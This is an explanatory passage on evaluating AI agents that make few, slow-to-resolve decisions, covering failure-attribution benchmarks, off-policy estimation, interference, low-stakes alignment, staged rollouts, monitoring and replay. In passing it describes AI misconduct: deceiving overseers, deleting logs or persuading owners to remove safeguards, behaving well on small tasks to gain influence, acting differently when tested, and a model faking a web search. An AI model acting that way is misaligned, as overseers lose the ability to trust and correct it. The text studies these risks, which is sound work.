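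Often no single step made the failure inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs of simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop to find the step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. The replays confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the task back, and by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. On three of their sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time, but on the failures with a confirmed step it does about as well as chance. For the same model, the share of failures with a confirmed step was 2% in the shop and 36% at the airline.

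Researchers can avoid disputed labels by inserting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some step and inserts an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that then fail. The method produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause.

But planting an error can leave traces that reveal where it is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs in which an agent plays text games. A simple classifier they trained to read the words of each step in isolation found the planted error in every run, while GPT-4.1, reading whole runs, found it in 59%. The planting had also removed the agent's written reasoning from all later steps, so picking the last step with any reasoning gave the right answer in 310 of the 311 runs. Language models trained on the labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to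 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

An owner's failures arise naturally. In a different benchmark, which includes both planted errors and natural failures, a word-based classifier found 66% of the planted errors but 20% of the natural failures, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural failures. Xu and Gao did not audit TracerTraj, so it is unclear how much of the 63% there comes from similar traces.

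Even when a failure has a definite cause, models are better at recognising the type of fault than its location. *VERSE* (2026) reports a test on 1,354 runs with one planted fault each. The model's list of suspected faults included the right type in 98.7% of runs, but it named the exact step in only 36.9%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models' internal activations contain information that is missing from their answers. They trained classifiers on the activations of small open models. For one of these models, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the step responsible for the outcome in 29% of the long runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 7%, depending on the prompting method. The classifiers were trained on the benchmark's labels, though, so some of their accuracy may come from learning where the labels tend to fall.

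Suppose the agent with fifty decisions a year fails on fifteen of them. At an accuracy of 39%, a model would find the right step in about six, and the owner wouldn't know which six. A developer with thousands of failures could still use such a model to find a common fault if its wrong answers were scattered over many steps, just as a large A/B test can detect a small difference.

### Judging a new version from the old version's logs

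An owner who can't find the faulty step may still be able to use logs of the old version to estimate whether a new version would have done better. This avoids the years it would take to test the new version on fresh decisions. Statisticians call it off-policy evaluation because the data come from a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) than the one being judged.

Importance sampling can estimate a new version's success rate from the old version's logs. Suppose a purchasing agent makes one choice between two bidders. The old version picks the cheaper bidder 80% of the time, and the new version would do so 40% of the time. In the logs, 70% of contracts with the cheaper bidder went well, as did 90% of those with the more expensive one. The owner gives each contract with the cheaper bidder a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each contract with the more expensive one a weight of 0.6/0.2 =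 3. The estimated success rate for the new version is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 = 82%, compared with 74% for the old version.

For a run with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a version takes action a in situation s, and T is the number of steps. If R is the outcome of a run, the average of w × R over the logged runs estimates the new version's average outcome. The estimate is right on average, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

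Suppose the old version does each step properly 90% of the time and the new version does so 99% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 for a proper step and 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 for a slip. Multiplying these ratios gives a run of 100 proper steps a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The new version would produce such a run 37% of the time, but the old version does so only about once in 37,600 runs. A typical 100-step run of the old version has ten slips and a weight of about one two-millionth.

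An owner with fifty logged runs will therefore almost always get an estimate near zero, as if the new version never succeeded. If one of the fifty is a flawless success, the estimate is about 276, or a success rate of 27,600%. Dividing by the sum of the weights brings it below 100%, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on that one run.

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) measures this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. In the example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.1² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 1.09 per step:

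| Steps in the run | Weight of a run without slips | Old runs needed to match one run of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 117 | 74 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 5,500 |

At fifty runs a year, the owner would need 110 years of logs to learn as much as from one run of the new version. Importance sampling is still useful for an agent that finishes its tasks in ten steps, or a platform's algorithm that makes one choice at a time.

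For a language model, the product has even more factors, because each action consists of many tokens and each token has its own ratio. *Stable Asynchrony* notes that small shifts in token probabilities can let a few samples dominate the result.

Researchers call this the curse of horizon. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that, strangely, the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps even if the old version chose at random. Its logs would then contain a bit of everything, so a moderately large set should be enough to judge any new version. But if there are two options per step and the new version always picks the same one, the average squared weight doubles at every step, reaching about 10³⁰ after 100 steps.

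### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to predict the results first and use the weights only to correct the prediction. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to runs with many steps. For a single choice, the estimate is

V + w × (R − Q),

where Q is the predicted result of the action that the old version took, and V is the predicted average result of the new version's choices. Suppose a model predicts that 65% of contracts with the cheaper bidder will go well and 85% of those with the dearer one, five points too low in both cases. Then V is 77%, and the weighted errors add five points on average, which gives the correct 82%. For longer runs, the method applies the same correction at each step, working back from the last.

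The estimate remains right on average, and its variance can be much lower if the predictions are good, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors. If the model predicts an even chance of success for the kettle launch, the error is half a success either way, and a weight of 13,800 turns that into 6,900 successes. The method also needs the old version's probabilities, which an owner who rents a model often can't see. Jiang and Li proved limits on how well any method can do, and showed that theirs reaches the limit in some cases.

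*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) weights situations instead of whole runs. For a warehouse agent, a situation might be the current stock and the open orders. The method estimates how much more often the new version would get into each situation than the old one, using only the old version's logs. Many different runs pass through the same stock level, and how the agent got there doesn't matter, so the method needs one ratio per situation instead of a product over all the earlier steps. A follow-up, *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019), combines these ratios with predictions and is accurate if either is accurate.

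This works if the description of the situation contains everything that affects the future and different runs reach the same situations. A language-model agent acts on the whole transcript so far, and two long transcripts are almost never identical. If we treat the transcript as the situation, the ratio for each situation is again the product of all the earlier ratios. A shorter description might leave out something that mattered, such as the note about the old survey. The method also gains nothing when one slip permanently ruins a run. The situation "no slips after 100 steps" is then 13,800 times as common under the new version, so its weight is as large as before.

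None of these methods helps with actions that the old version never took. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that collecting more runs of the old version doesn't guarantee a correct estimate in that case. If the old purchasing agent never asked for a third bid, its logs contain no evidence about the effect of asking for one.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a newer approach, which trains a model on the logs to generate runs that the new version might have produced. It doesn't require the old version's probabilities, and the logs can come from several versions with different instructions. A setting controls how strongly the new version's preferences shape the generated runs, and turning it up makes them somewhat less realistic. The owner has to trust the generated runs instead of the weights.

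### When one version changes the other's results

Random assignment avoids the problem of weights, because the new version makes its own decisions. But it compares versions fairly only if the treatment of one unit doesn't affect the outcome of another. Agents that share a market, a codebase or customers are likely to cause such effects, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose the good suppliers have room for only 30 of a firm's 50 contracts this year, and version B of the firm's agent answers suppliers faster than version A. In a test with 25 contracts each, B gets 20 of the 30 places and A gets 10, so B succeeds 80% of the time and A 40%. Few differences are large enough for a test of fifty decisions to detect, but this one is. The firm switches to B for everything, and next year 30 of its 50 contracts go well, the same number as if it had used A.

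Interference can also hide a real improvement. If version B of a coding agent writes better automatic tests, the tasks assigned to version A in the same codebase benefit too, and the measured gap shrinks. If B rewrites a shared module and breaks A's work, the measured gap grows. A customer's experience with one version can also affect how they respond to the other, for example when B grants a discount and the customer expects the same from A a month later.

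Pooling decisions across owners makes this worse. If 5,000 firms use the same purchasing agent, many of them will bid for the same suppliers. Firms with version B could then get better contracts in the developer's test only because B takes them from firms with version A.

The usual solution is to assign versions to whole clusters, which are groups of units that affect one another. The developer could divide the 5,000 firms into 100 regional markets and give every firm in a market the same version. In the correction for similar decisions, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, m is then the number of decisions per market, here 2,500 a year. If the correlation ρ between outcomes in the same market is 0.05, the correction divides the number of decisions by about 126. The pool's 250,000 decisions then carry as much information as about 2,000 independent ones, and the smallest gap that a one-year test will usually detect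 rises from 1.3 points to 5.8.

Adding firms to the existing markets would hardly help, because 100 markets with this correlation can never provide more information than 2,000 independent decisions (100 / 0.05). The developer needs more markets, but smaller markets are more likely to affect one another.

When there is only one market, the owner can use a switchback design, which gives everyone the same version for a period and picks the version for each period at random. For example, the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a week, and its customers tell one another how generous it is. If the owner assigns a version to each day, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.01, a year's 520,000 requests provide as much information as about 34,000 independent ones. The smallest detectable gap is then 1.4 points instead of 0.4.

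Each period has to be long enough for the previous version's effects to fade. Owners often discard the start of each period to reduce these effects. This lowers the test's precision only slightly, since the number of periods limits the test more than the number of requests. Lengthening the periods lowers it much more. If customers remember a generous refund for a week, and the correlation stays the same, weekly periods raise the smallest detectable gap to 3.6 points. With supply contracts, a place that version A takes in January is still occupied in December, so the manufacturer's periods would have to last at least a year. It would need ten years to try each version about five times.

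## When mistakes during the test are costly

A test that randomly assigns users, markets or weeks always gives some of them the worse version. A platform can accept this because its mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. But the manufacturer would have to let a possibly worse agent sign real supply contracts, which would still bind the firm after the test ended.

By the sample size rule, detecting a gap of δ takes 16σ²/δ² decisions per arm. If B is the worse version, its failure rate is higher by δ, so the test causes about 16σ²/δ more failures than using A for every decision. With success rates of 75% for A and 70% for B, that is about 67 extra failures. If each one is a €20 refund to the wrong customer, the test costs the owner about €1,300. If each one is a contract that loses €100,000, it costs €6.7 million. Smaller gaps lead to more extra failures, 336 for a one-point gap, because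 the test needs many more decisions.

An owner can limit the harm by stopping the test as soon as version B does badly, but only if the results come in before the test ends.

### A definition of low stakes

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of "low-stakes" that fits this problem well. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

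Christiano wanted to isolate one part of the alignment problem, which is finding a good objective to train a system on. If the stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee every strange situation. When conditions change, the system does badly for a while, the developers retrain it on the new cases, and the total harm stays small.

The formal version considers a system that makes T decisions in a row. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total value if the system chooses option y in decision t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Christiano uses two more quantities:

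- ρ is the most that Uₜ can differ between two options in any one decision. Because the definition assumes good decisions afterwards, ρ counts only the damage that they can't repair. A bad feed ranking has a tiny ρ, and a wiped database without a backup has a large one.
- k is the delay, counted in decisions. The developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

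The goal is a system whose total value falls short of an aligned system's by no more than the order of

ρk√T.

Suppose an agent signs three contracts for a firm. Compared with perfect purchasing, the first costs the firm €30,000 even if every later contract is right, the second costs nothing, and the third costs another €50,000. The total loss is €80,000, the sum of what each decision cost when the agent made it. In general, the loss is the sum of T such terms, each at most ρ, so a system that never learned could lose up to ρT. A system that learns from its errors loses less as it goes on. For one well-understood class of problems, mathematicians have proved that the standard training method, which adjusts a model slightly after each example, keeps the total loss to the order of ρ√T. The delay multiplies this by k, because the system may repeat a mistake before anyone can correct it. Christiano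 works through the case of k = 1 and expects longer delays to be basically the same.

Dividing the bound by ρT, the most the system could lose, gives k/√T:

| System | k | T | Bound on the loss | Share of the total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent, retrained every 100 cases | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000ρ | 10% |
| Fifty decisions a year, results within five months, over eight years | 20 | 400 | 400ρ | 100% |
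| Fifty decisions a year, results after a year, over ten years | 50 | 500 | 1,118ρ | 224% |

For the support agent, the bound is a useful guarantee because it is smaller than the most the agent could lose. In the second row it equals that maximum and in the third it exceeds it, so it guarantees nothing in either row. The bound is informative only when T is larger than k². For year-long contracts, that takes 2,500 decisions, or fifty years.

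The formula may overstate the loss from delays. Suppose k is 20 and the developer sorts the decisions into 20 interleaved series, with decisions 1, 21 and 41 in the same one. Each decision can then draw on all the earlier ones in its series. The loss is about ρ√(T/k) in each series of T/k decisions, or about ρ√(kT) across all k series. In the second row that comes to 89ρ, or 22% of the total. But both formulas leave out constants, which grow with how much the system has to learn. With only 400 decisions, the constants could easily push 22% back up to 100%.

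### What the bound takes for granted

The proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, so a training method that always moves downhill ends up at the bottom. Neural networks don't have this property. Christiano argues heuristically that if training can't find the best possible network, that handicaps the aligned system as much as any other, so a fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He thinks the experiments he knows of are consistent with this, but said he would revise his view if new evidence went against it.

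Christiano's argument also assumes that someone can measure the value of each decision, which he concedes is impossible in practice because the best choice may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one by the best available estimate. The manufacturer has no reliable early estimate of how a supplier will turn out, so this assumption leaves out most of the difficulty it faces.

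The system must also sometimes choose at random, so that each option has a well-defined value. A platform can shuffle a few posts, but few owners would let an agent sign with a supplier at random.

Finally, somebody has to retrain the system. An owner who rents a model can only rewrite its instructions, restrict it or switch to another. The developer can retrain it, but pooling decisions doesn't shorten the delay, so a fault in the agent could affect a whole year's 250,000 contracts before the first of them ends.

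### Has the low-stakes part been solved?

One reader who replied to Christiano's post argues that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes case largely solved, though the reader doesn't expect anything close to a formal proof. On this view, finding a good objective is mostly a solved problem too. The reply cites no specific evidence.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly supports this. OpenAI recovered quickly because most of the flattering answers did little harm individually and it could restore the previous version. But it had failed to find a good objective despite having one of the world's largest supplies of feedback.

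Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* warns against extending such optimism to alignment as a whole. It reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers feared, but that the hardest problem remains untouched. One person it quotes says current work is alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. The reader's claim concerns only low-stakes alignment, so this doesn't contradict it, but it does mean that success there is weak evidence about systems that can do great harm with a single decision.

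Christiano himself warns that low stakes don't make a system safe. He imagines a world where safeguards force any big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what it was doing, because each step could make things a little worse. Similarly, an agent that reorders parts for a few hundred euros at a time could leave a factory dependent on a single supplier within three years. No order would be large enough for anyone to question, and a two-week A/B test would probably show lower prices.

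### When trial and error stops working

Platforms improve their algorithms by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) discusses when this process fails. Two of his reasons, a sudden jump in abilities and a system that behaves well to deceive its overseers, are specific to his worry about AI that could wipe out humanity, but most of his examples are more ordinary.

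In one example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently instead, so the dashboard improves while the product gets worse over time. Wentworth thinks training AI on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults people notice and leaves the rest harder to see. Composer's habit of putting off risky edits was a mild version of this problem.

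Even without such incentives, a test covers only the questions that its designers thought to ask. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works and its owner shares the plans online, but the design can easily be turned into a bomb, which nobody had asked about. Leaded petrol is a real example of harm that nobody saw in testing. It made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory trial could have revealed the damage it did to people, because a test would have had to run for decades at large scale, as public use in effect did.

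An AI could point out the danger, but the owner would still have to check the claim. Wentworth describes a medieval lord who has never heard of explosives and watches an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says the ritual lets the enemy see from afar, the lord can't tell who is right by listening to them argue. He could find out by experiment, but he would be mixing explosives from a recipe he doesn't understand. An owner who wants to know whether an agent can be trusted with a production database faces a similar choice on a smaller scale.

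Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that humanity survived only because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. In Christiano's terms, ρ was bounded, as it is for most firms' agents, whose worst mistakes could ruin the firm but not the world.

One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that iteration can work to varying degrees, not just succeed or fail as he assumes, and that more of it may be enough to avert a disaster. Wentworth answered that ordinary business already supplies most of the useful iteration, because customers complain and companies fix what they complain about, so extra research of the same kind would change the outcome only in rare, in-between cases.

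The other commenter proposed "irreversible catastrophe" as a better name for the problem than a sudden jump in abilities, and Wentworth agreed. Trial and error will probably lead to a solution eventually, if one exists, but the attempts may run out first. Suppose a firm can survive two losses of €500,000 from overlooked liability clauses but not a third, and its agent will keep overlooking them until somebody fixes the fault. After each loss the owner tries a fix, which works half the time. In one firm out of four, both fixes will fail and a third loss will ruin the firm. A firm that could survive five losses would be ruined only about 3% of the time, even if its owner were no better at fixing agents.

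Some mistakes also end the learning process. Wentworth gives the example of an owner who acts on malicious advice from an AI. An agent that deletes its own logs or persuades its owner to remove a safeguard would have a similar effect.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of an extreme case, an AI of roughly human level that mostly accepts correction and is closely monitored. Its author agrees with Wentworth that careful iteration would probably fail to make such a system fully safe, but doubts that anyone can know this in advance. The post estimates a 25% chance of ruin from a jump in abilities, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the developers want. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. If they tend to occur together, it could be as high as 30%. The author presents these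 numbers as thinking out loud, so they are more useful as an illustration of how several moderate risks combine than as an estimate of the chance of success.

A critic replied that training acts on a system's outputs, so it can reward answers that sound like an honest search for faults without producing such a search. The critic added that people often misjudge hidden qualities when they rely on stand-ins that are easy to observe, but allowed that some fields make progress anyway, for example when enough customers can recognise bad work. The manufacturer has some protection of this kind, because its own customers will notice crushed packaging, though they won't notice an unfavourable price clause.

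### Goals that tests can't reach

Some goals are hard to reach by trial and error even when mistakes do little harm. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. A persuader can try many messages and keep those that work, but no quick measurement shows whether Bob has reached the right answer. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. He thinks people will notice and improve faulty measures for a while, but he fears that this work will become too complex for them.

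If an owner judged a purchasing agent by how often managers accept its advice, more tests would make the agent more persuasive without improving its advice.

A contributor to the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* argues that companies that chase short-term customer retention lose customers in the long run, so using a bad measure hurts their business. The argument is weaker when success depends on people who see only the easy measurement, such as politicians. It also applies to firms whose agents buy badly, but the effect is lower profits for the whole firm, perhaps years later, and managers would then have to work out that purchasing was the cause.

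### Making mistakes smaller

Owners can bring many decisions closer to the low-stakes setting by reducing ρ or k. The most common method is a staged rollout, in which a new version handles a small but growing share of the work. For example, if the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a week, its owner could give a new version 1% of them in the first week, 10% in the second and all of them after that. If the new version mishandles one request in twenty, it will make about five bad refunds in the first week, and the owner will almost certainly see a failure. Releasing it to everyone at once would produce about 500 bad refunds in the same week.

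Rollouts are much worse at catching rare failures. A serious mistake that the version makes once in 1,000 requests has a 10% chance of appearing in the first week and a 67% chance of appearing by the end of the second. One that happens once in 100,000 requests has a 99% chance of getting through both stages undetected. By the 3/n rule, ruling it out would take 300,000 requests without the mistake.

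Each stage also has to last until its results are known. With year-long contracts, three stages take three years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the version many times. An owner can instead increase the size of the decisions, from contracts of €5,000 to €50,000 and then €500,000. This keeps ρ small while the owner learns, but success with small contracts may be weak evidence of success with large ones, where suppliers negotiate harder and the clauses are different. Christiano also worries about AI systems that seek influence, which would have good reason to behave well on small tasks to get larger ones.

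Spending limits reduce ρ directly, but a limit per purchase isn't enough. An agent that may spend €1,000 at a time and makes 200 purchases between weekly reviews can spend €200,000 in that week. A weekly limit of €10,000 caps the part of ρk that comes from spending, however many purchases the agent makes. It doesn't cap other losses, such as those from a ruinous liability clause, which an agent can accept without spending anything.

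The third method is to keep actions reversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit coalition, classes financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data and sending messages as irreversible. It classes work in a sandbox, a closed test environment, as reversible, and actions through other companies' systems as reversible under some conditions. Owners can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, for example by having the agent save an email as a draft or move files to an archive that the system empties after thirty days. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, which suggests that owners could restrict those without slowing the rest much.

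The right to reverse a decision usually costs money, and it helps only if the owner learns of the mistake in time. Suppose three in ten suppliers turn out badly, and a bad one costs the manufacturer €150,000 over the year, spread evenly. For an extra €20,000, the manufacturer can buy the right to leave after three months. If the supplier is bad, the manufacturer then loses €37,500 in those months and spends €30,000 switching to a good one, so it saves €82,500 of the €150,000. The average saving is 0.3 × €82,500, or about €24,800, so the clause is just worth buying. If the manufacturer recognises only half of the bad suppliers within three months, the average saving falls to about €12,400, which is less than the clause costs.

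Owners can shorten that delay by monitoring the agent as it works. Partnership on AI recommends automated systems that flag unusual behaviour and then stop the agent or call a person, with checks before actions, during them and across whole sequences of steps. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may miss failures or overwhelm staff. Suppose an agent takes 50,000 actions a year and one in 1,000 is a serious mistake. A monitor that catches 90% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of the good actions will raise 45 real alarms and about 500 false ones. With about 11 false alarms for every real one, staff may start approving every flagged action.

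### Decisions that an owner can't split

Some decisions, such as settling a lawsuit, cannot be made on a smaller scale. Others lose value when they are divided. For example, a supplier may offer a low price because the manufacturer commits for a year. Splitting the order into twelve monthly contracts would remove most of the risk but also lose the discount.

Mistakes that reveal information are also difficult to handle. If an agent tells a supplier the highest price its firm would pay, it can't undo the disclosure, and a spending limit wouldn't have prevented it. The same is true of an apology that admits liability or a customer list sent to the wrong address. These mistakes are hard to catch with rules based on the size of an action because the actions can be very small.

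Small decisions can also add up to one large decision if many copies of an agent make them for the same reason. Copies at five thousand firms might each place a modest order with the same cheap supplier, which then takes on more work than it can finish and goes bankrupt. Each owner kept ρ small by its own calculation, but the copies chose so similarly that splitting the work among firms didn't spread the risk.

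A test can have high stakes even when the task itself is harmless. In 2026, agents under test harmed organisations that had no part in the tests. Before measuring how well an agent works, its owner therefore has to decide which networks, accounts and passwords it can reach, because ρ depends on everything the agent can do during the test.

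## Replaying and simulating rare decisions

An owner can avoid most of the damage from a test by running it where the agent's decisions have no effect. Because an agent is software, its owner can save a situation it faced, restore it later, and run as many copies as the budget allows, each with no memory of the others. Engineers call this a replay. A firm can't do this with a human purchasing manager, who would remember the first decision and can't be copied to compare old and new instructions.

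### One supplier choice, two thousand runs

Say the manufacturer kept everything its agent had in front of it before it signed the packaging contract, and now wants to compare that version with a new one. The replay has five steps:

1. The owner restores the situation just before the choice, including the bids, the emails, the references and the agent's instructions.
2. It cuts the agent off from the outside world. Messages to a supplier go to a program that answers in the supplier's place, and a signature binds nobody.
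3. It runs the old version 1,000 times and the new version 1,000 times.
4. It counts the choices. The old version signs with the cheaper bidder in 800 runs and the new one in 400.
5. It works out which of those choices were good.

The first four steps cost only €4,000 in computing, at €2 a run, and measure how often each version picks the cheaper bidder to within about three percentage points. For a single choice like this one, counting the choices also gives the probabilities needed for importance sampling, even if the owner rents the model.

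The fifth step is still as hard as before. The manufacturer knows how its own supplier performed over the year, but nobody knows how the losing bidder would have done. From the 2,000 runs we can tell that the two versions choose differently, but not which bidder was better. Even if all 1,000 copies of the new version picked the more expensive bidder, that would count as only one opinion, because their choices are not independent.

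A replay can also make a new version look better than it is. If the developer trained it on text written after the contract was signed, that text may mention that one of the bidders went bankrupt. The new version would then choose well in the replay, but it would have no such advantage in a decision next year.

### More runs or more cases

An owner who has saved all fifty of last year's decisions can replay each of them many times. How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from. Let C be the variance in the agent's success rate from case to case, W the variance between runs of the same case, m the number of cases and K the number of runs per case. The standard error of the agent's average success rate is

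√(C/m + W/(mK)).

For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the total variance is 0.21. If 0.10 of that is between cases and 0.11 is between runs of the same case, running each of a year's fifty cases once gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Running each case a thousand times reduces the margin to about 9 points. Only more cases can reduce it further, and they still arrive at fifty a year.

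Comparing two versions on the same cases helps more, because a hard case is hard for both. Let d be the share of cases on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. The number of cases a comparison needs is then about

7.8 × (d − δ²)/δ².

If A succeeds on 70% of cases and B on 75%, and d is 10%, the replay needs about 306 cases. That is six years of the owner's past decisions, while an A/B test would take 54 years. Where the two versions make the same choice, the owner doesn't need to know whether it was right. If they choose differently on a fifth of the cases, the owner has about 61 disagreements to settle, though it has seen the result of at most one of the two choices in each.

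### Four configurations on the same 44 invoices

Fixed cases work best when someone already knows the right answer to each one. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, Teo describes such a comparison from a master's project at MIT. Teo and a co-author worked with a company that processes more than $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents that investigates faulty invoices, resolves what it can and passes the rest to a person, then ran four configurations of it on the same 44 test invoices.

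The premium configuration, which combined the strongest reasoning model available with an expensive model for reading documents, came last. It resolved 40 of the 44 invoices (91%) without help, while a budget configuration resolved 95% and a mid-priced one resolved them all. Every failure occurred in spotting duplicate invoices, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules. According to Teo, the premium configuration did worse because its reasoning model hedged on borderline matches that a simpler model just flagged.

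The remaining configuration, which paired the premium agent with a cheaper document reader, used about 68% more computation per invoice because the agent first had to clean up messier text. Teo and the co-author also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor could send work back for another attempt. The supervised design was slower and used more computation, but both designs resolved the same invoices.

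Teo admits that 44 invoices is a small sample and doesn't present the results as a final ranking. The mid-priced configuration won all four cases where it and the premium one differed, but two equally good configurations would split four cases that unevenly one time in eight. The perfect score is also weak evidence of reliability, since by the 3/n rule it rules out only failure rates above about 7%. The finding about computation is probably firmer, because every invoice contributes a measurement to it, not just the few that failed.

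So an owner can learn something useful from a few dozen cases, especially about cost and which step goes wrong. But the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and Teo thinks the supervised design might do better on the ambiguous cases that people find hardest. Choosing a supplier is ambiguous in this way and has no answer key.

### OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has replayed far more situations than a single owner could collect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the model being tested write the next reply. Another model then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools had been used. From the results,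 they forecast how often each kind would occur after release and compared the forecasts with the real rates.

Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, the replay did no better overall than assuming no change, partly because many of the rates barely moved. It also made one large error, underestimating by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

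Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the live product. If the two had matched exactly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. For chats, matching them is mostly an engineering problem. It is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and other people's systems as they stood at the time. Rebuilding all of these is often impossible, and letting an untested model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the replay is supposed to prevent.

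OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. The simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and judged which was real. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

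That is an impressive result for code, but the researchers could copy most of the code exactly, and nobody can do that with a supplier. If the new version of the purchasing agent asks for a third bid, a simulator can write a plausible one. The real supplier might have offered a different price, though, and the comparison between versions may depend on that difference.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than conventional test runs are. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests.

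Williams and colleagues forecast how often a model would behave in ways a grader could identify from the reply alone, without knowing what happened to the user. An owner can use replay in the same way to find out how often an agent exceeds its spending limit or invents a reference. Finding out how often it picks a bad supplier also requires information about how the suppliers performed.

### Simulated people and two surrogate steps

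Some companies also hope to simulate the consequences of decisions by having language models play the customers. In one earlier system, AgentA/B, 1,000 simulated shoppers used two versions of Amazon's website. The difference between the versions was in the same direction as with people, but the simulated shoppers explored the site differently. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), all at Spotify, examine when such tests give the right answer for real people in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*.

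A test that treats the simulated response as a surrogate for the human one needs the same assumptions as the surrogate index, with the simulated response as the early measurement.

Persson and colleagues used a language model to simulate A/B tests from the archive of Upworthy, a website that randomly showed its readers different headlines for the same article. In 417 of the tests they used, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real readers, the questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged its answers. The predictions also showed a lower click rate for questions, but the difference was only 0.045 points, 39% of the real effect.

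Persson and colleagues next used real click rates from a larger set of 3,603 tests to learn how to convert the model's predictions into human ones. Their two best conversions gave effects of 0.072 and 0.079 points. They conclude that this closes the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the estimates are still about a third too small, and the data are too noisy to tell whether chance explains the shortfall. To check whether the model had memorised the headlines, they gave it the first four words of 300 of them, and it never came close to completing one.

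Asking the model repeatedly matters because a single answer is noisy, and a conversion learned from noisy answers shrinks the effect. In a simple linear case the analyst recovers a share

V / (V + σ²/K)

of the true effect, where V is the variance of the model's average answer across comparable units, σ² the variance between its answers to the same question, and K the number of answers averaged. If V and σ² are equal, one answer recovers half of the effect and ten recover 91%. As with the supplier, though, averaging removes only the randomness. A false belief about what readers like will be there in every answer.

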